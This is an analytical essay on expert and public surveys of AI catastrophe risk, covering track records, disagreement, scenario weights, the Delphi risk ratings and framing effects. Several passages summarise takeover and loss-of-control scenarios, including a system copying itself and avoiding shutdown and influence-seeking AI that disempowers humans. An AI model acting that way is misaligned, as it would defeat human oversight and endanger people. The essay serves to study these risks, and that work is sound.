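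Asking outsiders avoids the circularity, but they know less about the subject. AI researchers who do not work on safety know how the systems function, though they may have a professional interest in believing their work is harmless. Superforecasters have less at stake, but most had no special knowledge of AI before the tournament, and the public knows the least. A benchmark could still use one of these groups if there were an independent reason to trust its estimates, such as a good forecasting record, familiarity with the arguments or a change of mind after debate.

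### Track records

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so its organisers could test whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

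Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
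| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four events favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the probabilities would favour them by about 65 to one, but that would require the events to be independent. They are far from it, because all four could have resulted from a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. The events are still some evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better in 2022.

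Short-run forecasting accuracy is much weaker evidence of good judgement about extinction than about near-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts most worried about AI made much the same near-term forecasts as the least worried. The exception was the public, whose more accurate members tended to give lower estimates of existential risk.

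Averaging the estimates of the most accurate experts therefore gives roughly the same number as averaging those of the least accurate. The high and low estimates may still not be equally good, because the study could have missed a weak relationship between accuracy and estimates of risk. With 80 or 90 people in a group, chance alone can produce correlations of about 0.2 in either direction. The short-term questions also covered bioweapons, carbon capture and nuclear arsenals as well as AI, and many concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Individual forecasters could not beat a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the existing trend. Success on such questions may reveal little about how well someone understands a technology that might break with past trends.

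More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would count against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but people could still disagree about whether such a system will kill everyone.

### Familiarity with safety arguments

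Another way to choose experts is to favour those who know the arguments about AI risk, on the theory that sceptics have not come across them. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

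Respondents rated their familiarity with several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

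The second cluster knew more of the safety literature. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off. Among the rest, 41% did. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract puts the share who had heard of it at 21%, but that is the share who claimed to know it well or fairly well.)

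Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research more than from disagreement with its premises. The correlations are too weak to establish that. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, and so accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks, may have produced part of the pattern by themselves. Only seven of them seem to have rated the nine statements, since their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh.

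The survey included a small experiment that could have distinguished between these explanations. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a journalist at *WIRED*. The *WIRED* article did not mention extinction and served as the comparison. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage ought to have changed some minds. But the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

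Choosing experts by their familiarity with safety terminology would also bring the circularity back. The people who know it best are mostly safety researchers, so their field would be judged by its own standards. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so choosing experts by their knowledge of those concepts would favour the less worried.

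### Eight weeks of argument

If ignorance explained the gap, long discussion between the two sides should close it. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's four months of discussion did not. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months' discussion alongside a dozen other topics was not enough to absorb them.

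In April and May 2023, some of the same organisers ran a smaller project that answered much of this objection, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

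The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, strictly defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. If the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as a present harm, the sceptics would have given catastrophe research 9% of the effort before the project and 11% after it, and the concerned group 96% before and 95% after.

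Persuasion may explain little of even that small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, and people with extreme estimates at recruitment often give more moderate ones later, even if nobody tries to persuade them.

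The project makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to ignorance of the arguments. After a median of 80 hours' work, the sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well, and they still put the chance of catastrophe at about one in 800. But the 22 participants were not a random sample. Many of Field's respondents had barely heard of the arguments, and some might change their minds after studying them for as long.

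### What would change their minds

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that should be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a finding would worry them more than theoretical arguments did, and concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much the answer should narrow the gap between them. For the median pair, the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

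An example in the study shows why even a good question narrows the gap so little. A sceptic begins at 1% and thinks that some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, she raises her estimate to 3.4%, and if it does not, she lowers it to 0.4%. A concerned participant begins at 25% and has identified a reassuring sign with the same chance of appearing. If it appears, he lowers his estimate to 6.2%, and if it does not, he raises it to 29.7%. The sceptic's estimate stays below the concerned participant's whatever happens, and in the most likely outcome, where neither sign appears, they end up further apart than they began.

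The two groups were also looking for different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions dealt mostly with alignment research, and the sceptics' with lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Progress on many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI mattered little to either group, so the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are less useful for choosing between the groups than they might seem. A change of mind among their own peers would move both groups. This could mean that people defer to those around them, or that they expect their peers to change their minds only for good reasons.

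The two groups' estimates reflected different expectations about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that even an advanced AI would find it hard to kill every human. Concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, it has often been fatal to others, as it was for large mammals on most continents. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than sceptics did.

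Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from very different material. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, claims about cause and effect accounted for 40% of the basic points of disagreement and forecasts for 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Claims about present facts made up 19% and values 11%, both below their share. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and people often leave their values unstated, though the method tries to recover them. If the finding is right, choosing whose estimates to use as the benchmark means choosing a theory of how AI will develop more than a set of moral priorities. In the debate about AI and human relationships, values and definitions seemed to matter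 more, although that sample was too small to be sure. Forecasts may therefore be unable to settle some disagreements about how catastrophe compares with harms such as dependence on chatbots.

The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Many sceptics also found their own estimates alarming; one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to a thousand years and added other severe outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%.

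At those probabilities, and with outcomes ten times as bad as a present harm, the two groups would give catastrophe research 75% and 80% of the effort. But they expect the danger at different times. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Someone who thinks the danger is four centuries away may doubt that a paper written now will still help by then, and would therefore rate today's research as less tractable and give it a smaller share of the effort.

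## How experts divide the risk among scenarios

Claims that researchers study the wrong mix of catastrophes depend most on scenario weights, the shares of the total risk that experts assign to each scenario. This is because the weights, unlike the overall probability of catastrophe, do not cancel out when people divide research among routes to the same catastrophe. A 2020 survey asked safety researchers for their weights. A larger 2025 study asked a broader panel to rate 24 risks, and those ratings can be converted into benchmark shares in several ways.

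### Five routes to existential catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance to take part in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 did. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then give the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

Three of the scenarios involve AI systems that pursue goals people do not share. In the first, which the survey called "Superintelligence" after Nick Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. The other two come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In one, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and once those systems are capable enough, humans die out or lose all control of the future. In the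 other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the example of a robot police officer that lowers the crime rate by making crimes harder to report.

The last two scenarios start with human decisions. One is a war that leads to existential catastrophe but would not have without advances in AI. The other is deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war, for instance by terrorists who use it to design a bioweapon.

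On average, experts gave the five scenarios similar weights. The median weight was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios". (Medians of shares need not add up to 100%.) The means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other".

Individual answers varied far more than these averages. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the interquartile ranges were between 15 and 31 percentage points. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their own weights. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die).

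The range from 5% to 20% spans a factor of four, much less than the factor of 25 between the quartiles for overall catastrophe probability in the 2024 survey of AI researchers. The safety researchers who gave this range also disagreed more about the total risk, with estimates from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten, which drew on the unpublished full paper. But a factor of four is enough to reverse a judgement about skew. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, a field that gave "Superintelligence" 10% of its effort would have a skew ratio of 2 using the lower quartile and 0.5 using the upper.

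### Averages that match almost nobody

The survey's means are close to an even split of 16.7% for each of the six options, but few respondents can have split their own weights so evenly. Clarke and colleagues found that 96% of them gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. If someone's weights add up to 100%, giving three options 10% or less each leaves at least 70% for the other three.

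Clarke and colleagues also compared the answers with an extreme case in which respondents form six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The average distance from the mean would then be about 28 percentage points. In the survey it was 9 to 18 points, depending on the scenario.

Scenarios can have near-equal average weights even when each expert gives one scenario far more weight than the rest. Imagine six researchers and six scenarios, A to F. Each researcher gives a different scenario a weight of 50% and the other five 10% each. Every scenario then has a median weight of 10% and a mean of 16.7%, much like the five scenarios in the survey. Suppose the field devotes half its effort to scenario A and a tenth to each of the others. The table compares three ways of judging this division of effort.

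| Whose weights set the benchmark | Skew ratio of A | Skew ratio of B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all six researchers | 3 | 0.6 |
| Researcher who favours A | 1 | 1 |
| Researcher who favours B | 5 | 0.2 |
| Each of the other four | 5 | 1 |

The field's effort is badly skewed relative to the averaged benchmark, although it exactly matches one researcher's weights. The average reflects opinion on A fairly well, since five of the six researchers would call A over-studied. It is misleading for B, where the averaged ratio of 0.6 suggests neglect but five of the six think B gets exactly the right amount of work. Dividing effort evenly would meet the averaged benchmark but would not match any researcher's own weights.

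It might seem better to sort the experts into a few schools of thought and give each its own benchmark. The survey offers little support for that, because the weights people gave to different scenarios were only weakly correlated. Knowing that someone worries about war says little about whether they also worry about misuse. (Clarke and colleagues had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, which may have hidden stronger correlations.)

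Professional background explains only some of the variation. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave more to the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the right goals. The gap looked like roughly 10% versus 15%, although the graphs were hard to read. A panel drawn entirely from one group would therefore produce a benchmark share up to 50% larger than a panel drawn from the other. This bias is far weaker than in the earlier example of loss-of-control and pandemic researchers, who gave their own topics 80%.

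The weights may also be out of date, since the survey took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. By 2020, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field, and most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years. Given how much opinions had already changed, anyone using the weights as a benchmark for today's research should not assume that opinions have stayed the same since.

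### Twenty-four risks and one panel

The safety researchers had considered only existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about a wider set of dangers over the five years to 2030, including fraud, discrimination and environmental harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The results appeared in June 2026.

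The experts rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines dozens of earlier lists. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths. They rated only risks they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns.

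These answers provide three possible benchmarks: mean severity (the average level of harm on a scale from 1 to 5), the probability of catastrophic harm, and votes for the top concerns. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, assuming that governments and companies take no new measures. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | Share of experts naming it a top concern |
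|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 23.5% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Outside the top five |

Dividing effort among these five risks in proportion to mean severity would give each almost exactly a fifth. Dividing it in proportion to the probability of catastrophe would give dangerous capabilities 24% and false information 14%. A project that spent 17% of its effort on false information would therefore be neglecting it by the severity benchmark and over-studying it by the probability benchmark, even though both benchmarks use the same people's answers to the same question.

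The scale is one reason mean severity varies so little. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score multiplies each severity level's number by its probability and adds up the results. Catastrophic harm counts as 5 and severe harm as 4, but the losses they stand for are much further apart. A severe financial loss is between $100 million and $10 billion, and a catastrophic one is between $100 billion and $10 trillion or more. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are $1 billion and $1 trillion.

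Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm, while another has a 20% chance of causing catastrophic harm and otherwise causes negligible harm. The first scores 4 and the second only 1.8, but the expected loss is $1 billion from the first and about $200 billion from the second. The probability of catastrophe is a better measure than the score for a benchmark meant to follow expected harm, because catastrophic outcomes contribute nearly all of the expected loss. It is still crude, since a disaster that kills two million people and one that kills everybody both count as catastrophic.

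The votes ranked the risks differently, with weapons and cyberattacks first, followed by power centralisation and disinformation, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. Overreliance on AI was eighth by votes but 20th by severity, so the research on dependence and deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard want would look more neglected if votes set the benchmark. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may come to mind more easily for people outside their own field, or that the experts cared about harms the severity scale did not capture. Even the most popular choice got votes from only about a quarter of the panel, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have got if everyone had picked three at random.

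### How far the panel disagreed

The confidence intervals in the table and the number of raters give a rough estimate of how much individual experts differed. Using the standard error formula, the standard deviation is about 20 percentage points for competitive dynamics and for false information, 27 for dangerous capabilities, and 29 for power centralisation and for weapons and cyberattacks. Each is larger than the corresponding mean. Since probabilities can't be below zero, many experts probably gave low estimates while a minority gave very high ones.

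Saeri and colleagues likewise found that experts disagreed most about the extremes. Typical scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record to guide estimates (AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation) than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. Estimates for weapons and cyberattacks also varied widely, which does not quite fit this pattern, perhaps because that category includes biological and autonomous weapons.

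Some of the differences between risks may come from who rated them. When one person rates every risk, general pessimism cancels out in the shares. It may not in the Delphi study, because each risk had a different set of raters. Suppose the people who rate risk A would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe, while those who rate risk B would give every risk 10%. Both groups think A and B are equally likely, but A's benchmark share is twice as large as B's. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about the subjects they work on. If all specialists exaggerated by the same factor, the shares would not change, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

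### What happens to the order after mitigation

The experts rated each risk a second time, assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Mean severity fell fairly uniformly, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but the probability of catastrophe fell less evenly. The table shows six risks for which both figures are available. The figures for environmental harm were reported by the trade news site PPC Land.

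| Risk | No new measures | With mitigations | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

Environmental harm and competitive dynamics have almost the same original probability. If all the effort were divided among these six risks in proportion to their original probabilities, each of these two would get about 15%. Using the probabilities that remain after mitigation would give environmental harm 19% and competitive dynamics 11%. Using the amount by which mitigation lowers each probability would give them 10% and 20%.

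The right column to use depends on what would happen without further research. If governments and companies will take the measures anyway, the research can reduce only the risk that remains afterwards. If they cannot take the measures until researchers have done more work, the fall in risk better indicates how much good the research could do.

However, the fall is an imperfect measure of tractability. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts may have thought mitigation easier for some risks, or may have known that it was already under way. High probabilities also have more room to fall. The study deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. Some obvious ones, such as competition law, have little to do with safety research. The study included no direct question about how tractable each risk was.

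The team has not settled on a single order for the risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's online tool, *AI Priority Risk View*, lets users sort them by severity level, mean severity or the effect of mitigation. This helps users explore the answers, but it also lets someone who wants to show that a topic is neglected choose the order that supports that claim.

### Where one category ends and the next begins

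Benchmark shares also depend on how the list divides up the risks. Three of the six options in the 2020 survey involved misaligned AI. The median respondent gave those three a total of 50%, the same as an even split among the six options would give them. If Clarke and colleagues had listed one misalignment scenario and three kinds of misuse among the six, an even split would have given misalignment 17%. The match may be a coincidence, since few individuals split their weights evenly. But people who have little confidence in their answers might well rely on how the list is divided.

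The same problem is easier to see in the Delphi study, which groups 24 risks into seven domains. Two of those domains contain six risks each, while the one on human–computer interaction contains only overreliance and loss of human agency. If all 24 risks had the same mean severity, each of the larger domains would get 25% of the effort and human–computer interaction would get 8%. If overreliance were then split into emotional dependence, deskilling and misplaced trust in emergencies, each with the old score, the domain's share would rise to 15% without any increase in concern about it.

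Overlapping categories cause double counting. Saeri and colleagues use "weapons and cyberattacks" for cases where people deliberately use AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities" for the harm such capabilities could cause through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. If the two categories cover separate catastrophes, their combined probability is 42.5%, and together they should get 47% of the effort devoted to the five most severe risks. If every catastrophe in the smaller category also belongs to the larger one, the combined probability is 21.5% and their share is 31%. Giving them 40% of the effort would therefore be too little in the first case and too much in the second.

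Double counting probably affects the rest of the list too. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%, so the probabilities add up to more than 200%. The total can exceed 100% because several catastrophes could happen and one catastrophe could involve several risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. These probabilities are therefore not scenario weights, and dividing each by the total would not give the chances of separate routes to catastrophe.

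Some of the listed risks are mainly causes of others. One Delphi expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it leads directly to racing between developers and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its consequences already appear under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, and two experts who expect the same future could give very different ratings depending on which they choose. The choice also affects whether to count interpretability papers under lack of transparency or under misalignment.

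The "other scenarios" option poses a different problem because it had the largest weight in the 2020 survey and no fixed content. Some respondents described what they had in mind, but most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Researchers cannot easily work on a danger that nobody has described, so anyone building a benchmark has to decide whether to include the quarter of the average weight that went to "other". Suppose each of the five named scenarios has a weight of 15%, "other" has 25%, and war receives 18% of the field's effort. If "other" stays in the benchmark, war's skew ratio is 1.2. Dropping it and scaling the rest up to 100% raises war's benchmark share to 20% and lowers its ratio to 0.9. Keeping "other" makes more sense if some of the field's effort goes into looking for new scenarios, which Clarke and colleagues recommend.

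Even well-divided scenarios do not correspond directly to research fields. The 2020 survey would count a bioweapon as misuse if terrorists released it, but as war if it were used in a war brought about by AI, so the survey provides no separate weight for biorisk.

In 2023 a reader named Maxime Riche matched each of the survey's scenarios to a field that might prevent it, and calculated that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hard version of the alignment problem. Clarke replied that the survey could not support such conclusions, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and the fields did not match them one to one. Better cooperation, for example, could make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Clarke thought it would be more useful to compare specific plans than whole fields.

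Riche answered that uncertain estimates are still usable when nobody has better ones, and that the overlap between the misalignment scenarios and the other two did not seem large. He asked whether the survey at least implied that the main fields were within a factor of ten of each other in importance. That seems right for the averages, since the six mean weights differ by less than a factor of two. Many individuals would not agree, because 77% of respondents gave some scenario 5% or less, and any of them who gave another scenario more than 50% rated it more than ten times as likely. Clarke's objection about cooperation is harder to answer. If one kind of work reduces several risks, its benchmark share should include part of each risk's weight, but neither survey asked experts how large those parts are.

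## How wording, definitions and stated conditions change the answers

Two surveys can give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe because their questions describe the same event in different words or describe different events. When only the wording differs, the gap is a framing effect, and the two sets of answers cannot both be right. Answers to a question about extinction and a question about a million deaths can both be right, but it is a mistake to compare them as if they measured the same thing. Published estimates of AI risk have both problems, often at once.

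### Percentages and odds

The organisers of the 2022 tournament found that the public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the question was asked. They surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would cause extinction by then. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample gave their answers as a "1-in-X" chance after reading ten examples of other probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

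The public's estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower in odds than in percentages, although the event and the deadline were the same. If a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as a present harm that is certain to happen, then on the same assumptions as before, catastrophe research would get 67% of the effort based on the answer in percentages and 0.0003% based on the answer in odds.

The balance between AI and other causes of extinction changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to how individuals divide the risk, but asking for odds seems to have shrunk both estimates by a similar factor. Shrinking every risk by the same factor leaves the benchmark shares unchanged, just as changing the overall probability of catastrophe does. Claims that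 researchers study the wrong catastrophes may therefore still hold under a framing effect that would make a comparison with present harms meaningless.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have moved the answers. People usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for rain or elections, so the format alone may influence how big a number they give. The examples may also have served as anchors, since the median answers were not far from the odds of a newborn becoming president. Telling the two explanations apart would take at least two more groups, one answering in percentages after reading that the risk from lightning is 0.0003%, and one answering in odds after reading only about common events such as rolls of a die.

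### Whether experts are as easily moved

The organisers tested the odds format only on the public. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute that ran the tournament expected a smaller effect on the tournament's main participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If answering in odds lowered the AI researchers' 2024 median from 10% to 1%, and the catastrophe were ten times as bad as the present harm, catastrophe research's share would fall from 50% to 9%.

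AI Impacts doubts that people who write 5% mean something tiny, because someone who thinks in whole numbers and believes the risk is one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1. But the college graduates first gave extinction a median probability of 5% and then one of 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. If considering other rare events lowered people's answers, one might expect these researchers to give lower estimates. This is weak evidence too, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

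AI Impacts argues more convincingly that answers of 10% or 50% are unlikely to be failed attempts to express a chance of one in a million, and that too many researchers give such answers to ignore them. It adds that it knows of only one observation of the odds effect, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

The format of a question changes experts' answers in other forecasts. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents gave the probability of this happening within a fixed number of years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Others gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The organisers assigned the formats at random, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys found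 a difference in the same direction.

Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked about occupations instead of tasks. The forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Framing may not explain the whole gap, because only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after separate questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. By contrast, showing half the respondents an additional example of safety research, on bias in AI models, made no difference to their answers about how much society should prioritise such research.

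### Answers that must add up to 100%

AI Impacts also asks all its respondents to assume that machines better than people at every task will exist, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2,704 researchers who answered in 2023 gave the worst outcome a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

In this format, the five probabilities must add up to 100%, so people cannot change one without changing another. Someone with no firm view may start from an equal split of 20% each and adjust too little, leaving too much probability on rare outcomes. A confident sceptic who wants to give extinction a one-in-a-million chance has to make the other four answers add up to 99.9999%.

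The format may also discourage very high answers. When AI Impacts asked a random part of the same sample directly about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes in the five-outcome question. "Extremely bad" outcomes surely include extinction, and the five-outcome question assumes that very advanced machines will exist, which should raise the risk if it changes it at all. Consistent respondents would have given that question the higher figure, unless they expected less advanced AI to cause much of the harm. Perhaps the list of outcomes reminded them that AI could also turn out well, or the direct question made them think only about extinction. The median was 5% both times, so the difference came from people who gave higher answers.

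### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts asked three versions of the direct question, varying the event as well as the wording, and gave each version to a random part of the sample. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording, medians and means. The shares in the last column come from Grace and colleagues.

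| Cause and deadline, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Adding a deadline narrows the event, so the answers should not rise, and they fell slightly. The two means imply that researchers expect almost 90% of the total risk to come within a century.

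Specifying loss of control also narrows the event, since AI could cause extinction in other ways, such as through a bioweapon that someone deliberately built with its help. This should have lowered the answers, but they were higher. Sampling error could explain part of the difference, though the same version also had the higher median in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version. Stating a cause can make an outcome easier to imagine and so seem more likely. If that is the reason, the framing effect outweighed the effect of narrowing the event.

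In 2024 the mean answer was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for all three versions combined, so the two narrower versions must have averaged about 18%. In 2023 the narrower versions averaged 16.9%, slightly more than the general question. Researchers as a group did not treat the narrower events as clearly less likely in either year.

### The dispute over the survey's framing

Some AI researchers object to the survey's whole approach. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he objected to being told to assume that machines will surpass people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning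 researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI would be capable of.

AI Impacts replies that it asks about outcomes like extinction in four ways, and that the median answer to each was 5% or 10% in 2023. It also had half the respondents answer questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Even researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of very advanced AI gave a median answer of 5% to the direct questions.

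These checks answer some of the criticism. Of the four questions, the one asked on the assumption that very advanced machines exist had the lowest mean, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the estimates. But estimates made under that assumption are easy to misquote as the overall risk. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance if such machines exist, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they ever will, puts the risk from them at 5%. Van Erven is right that the questions leave the mechanism vague, but naming one might not lower the estimates, since the only version that named a cause had the highest mean.

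All four questions mentioned human extinction and asked for percentages, so the agreement between their answers doesn't show how people would respond if AI Impacts changed either feature. The medians also make the answers look more consistent than they are, because so many people choose 5% or 10%. The means ranged from 9% to 19.4%. If effort were divided in proportion to expected harm, and a catastrophe were ten times as bad as a present harm that is certain, catastrophe research would get between 47% and 66% of the effort, depending on which mean was used. AI Impacts lists inconsistency across framings among the survey's main weaknesses.

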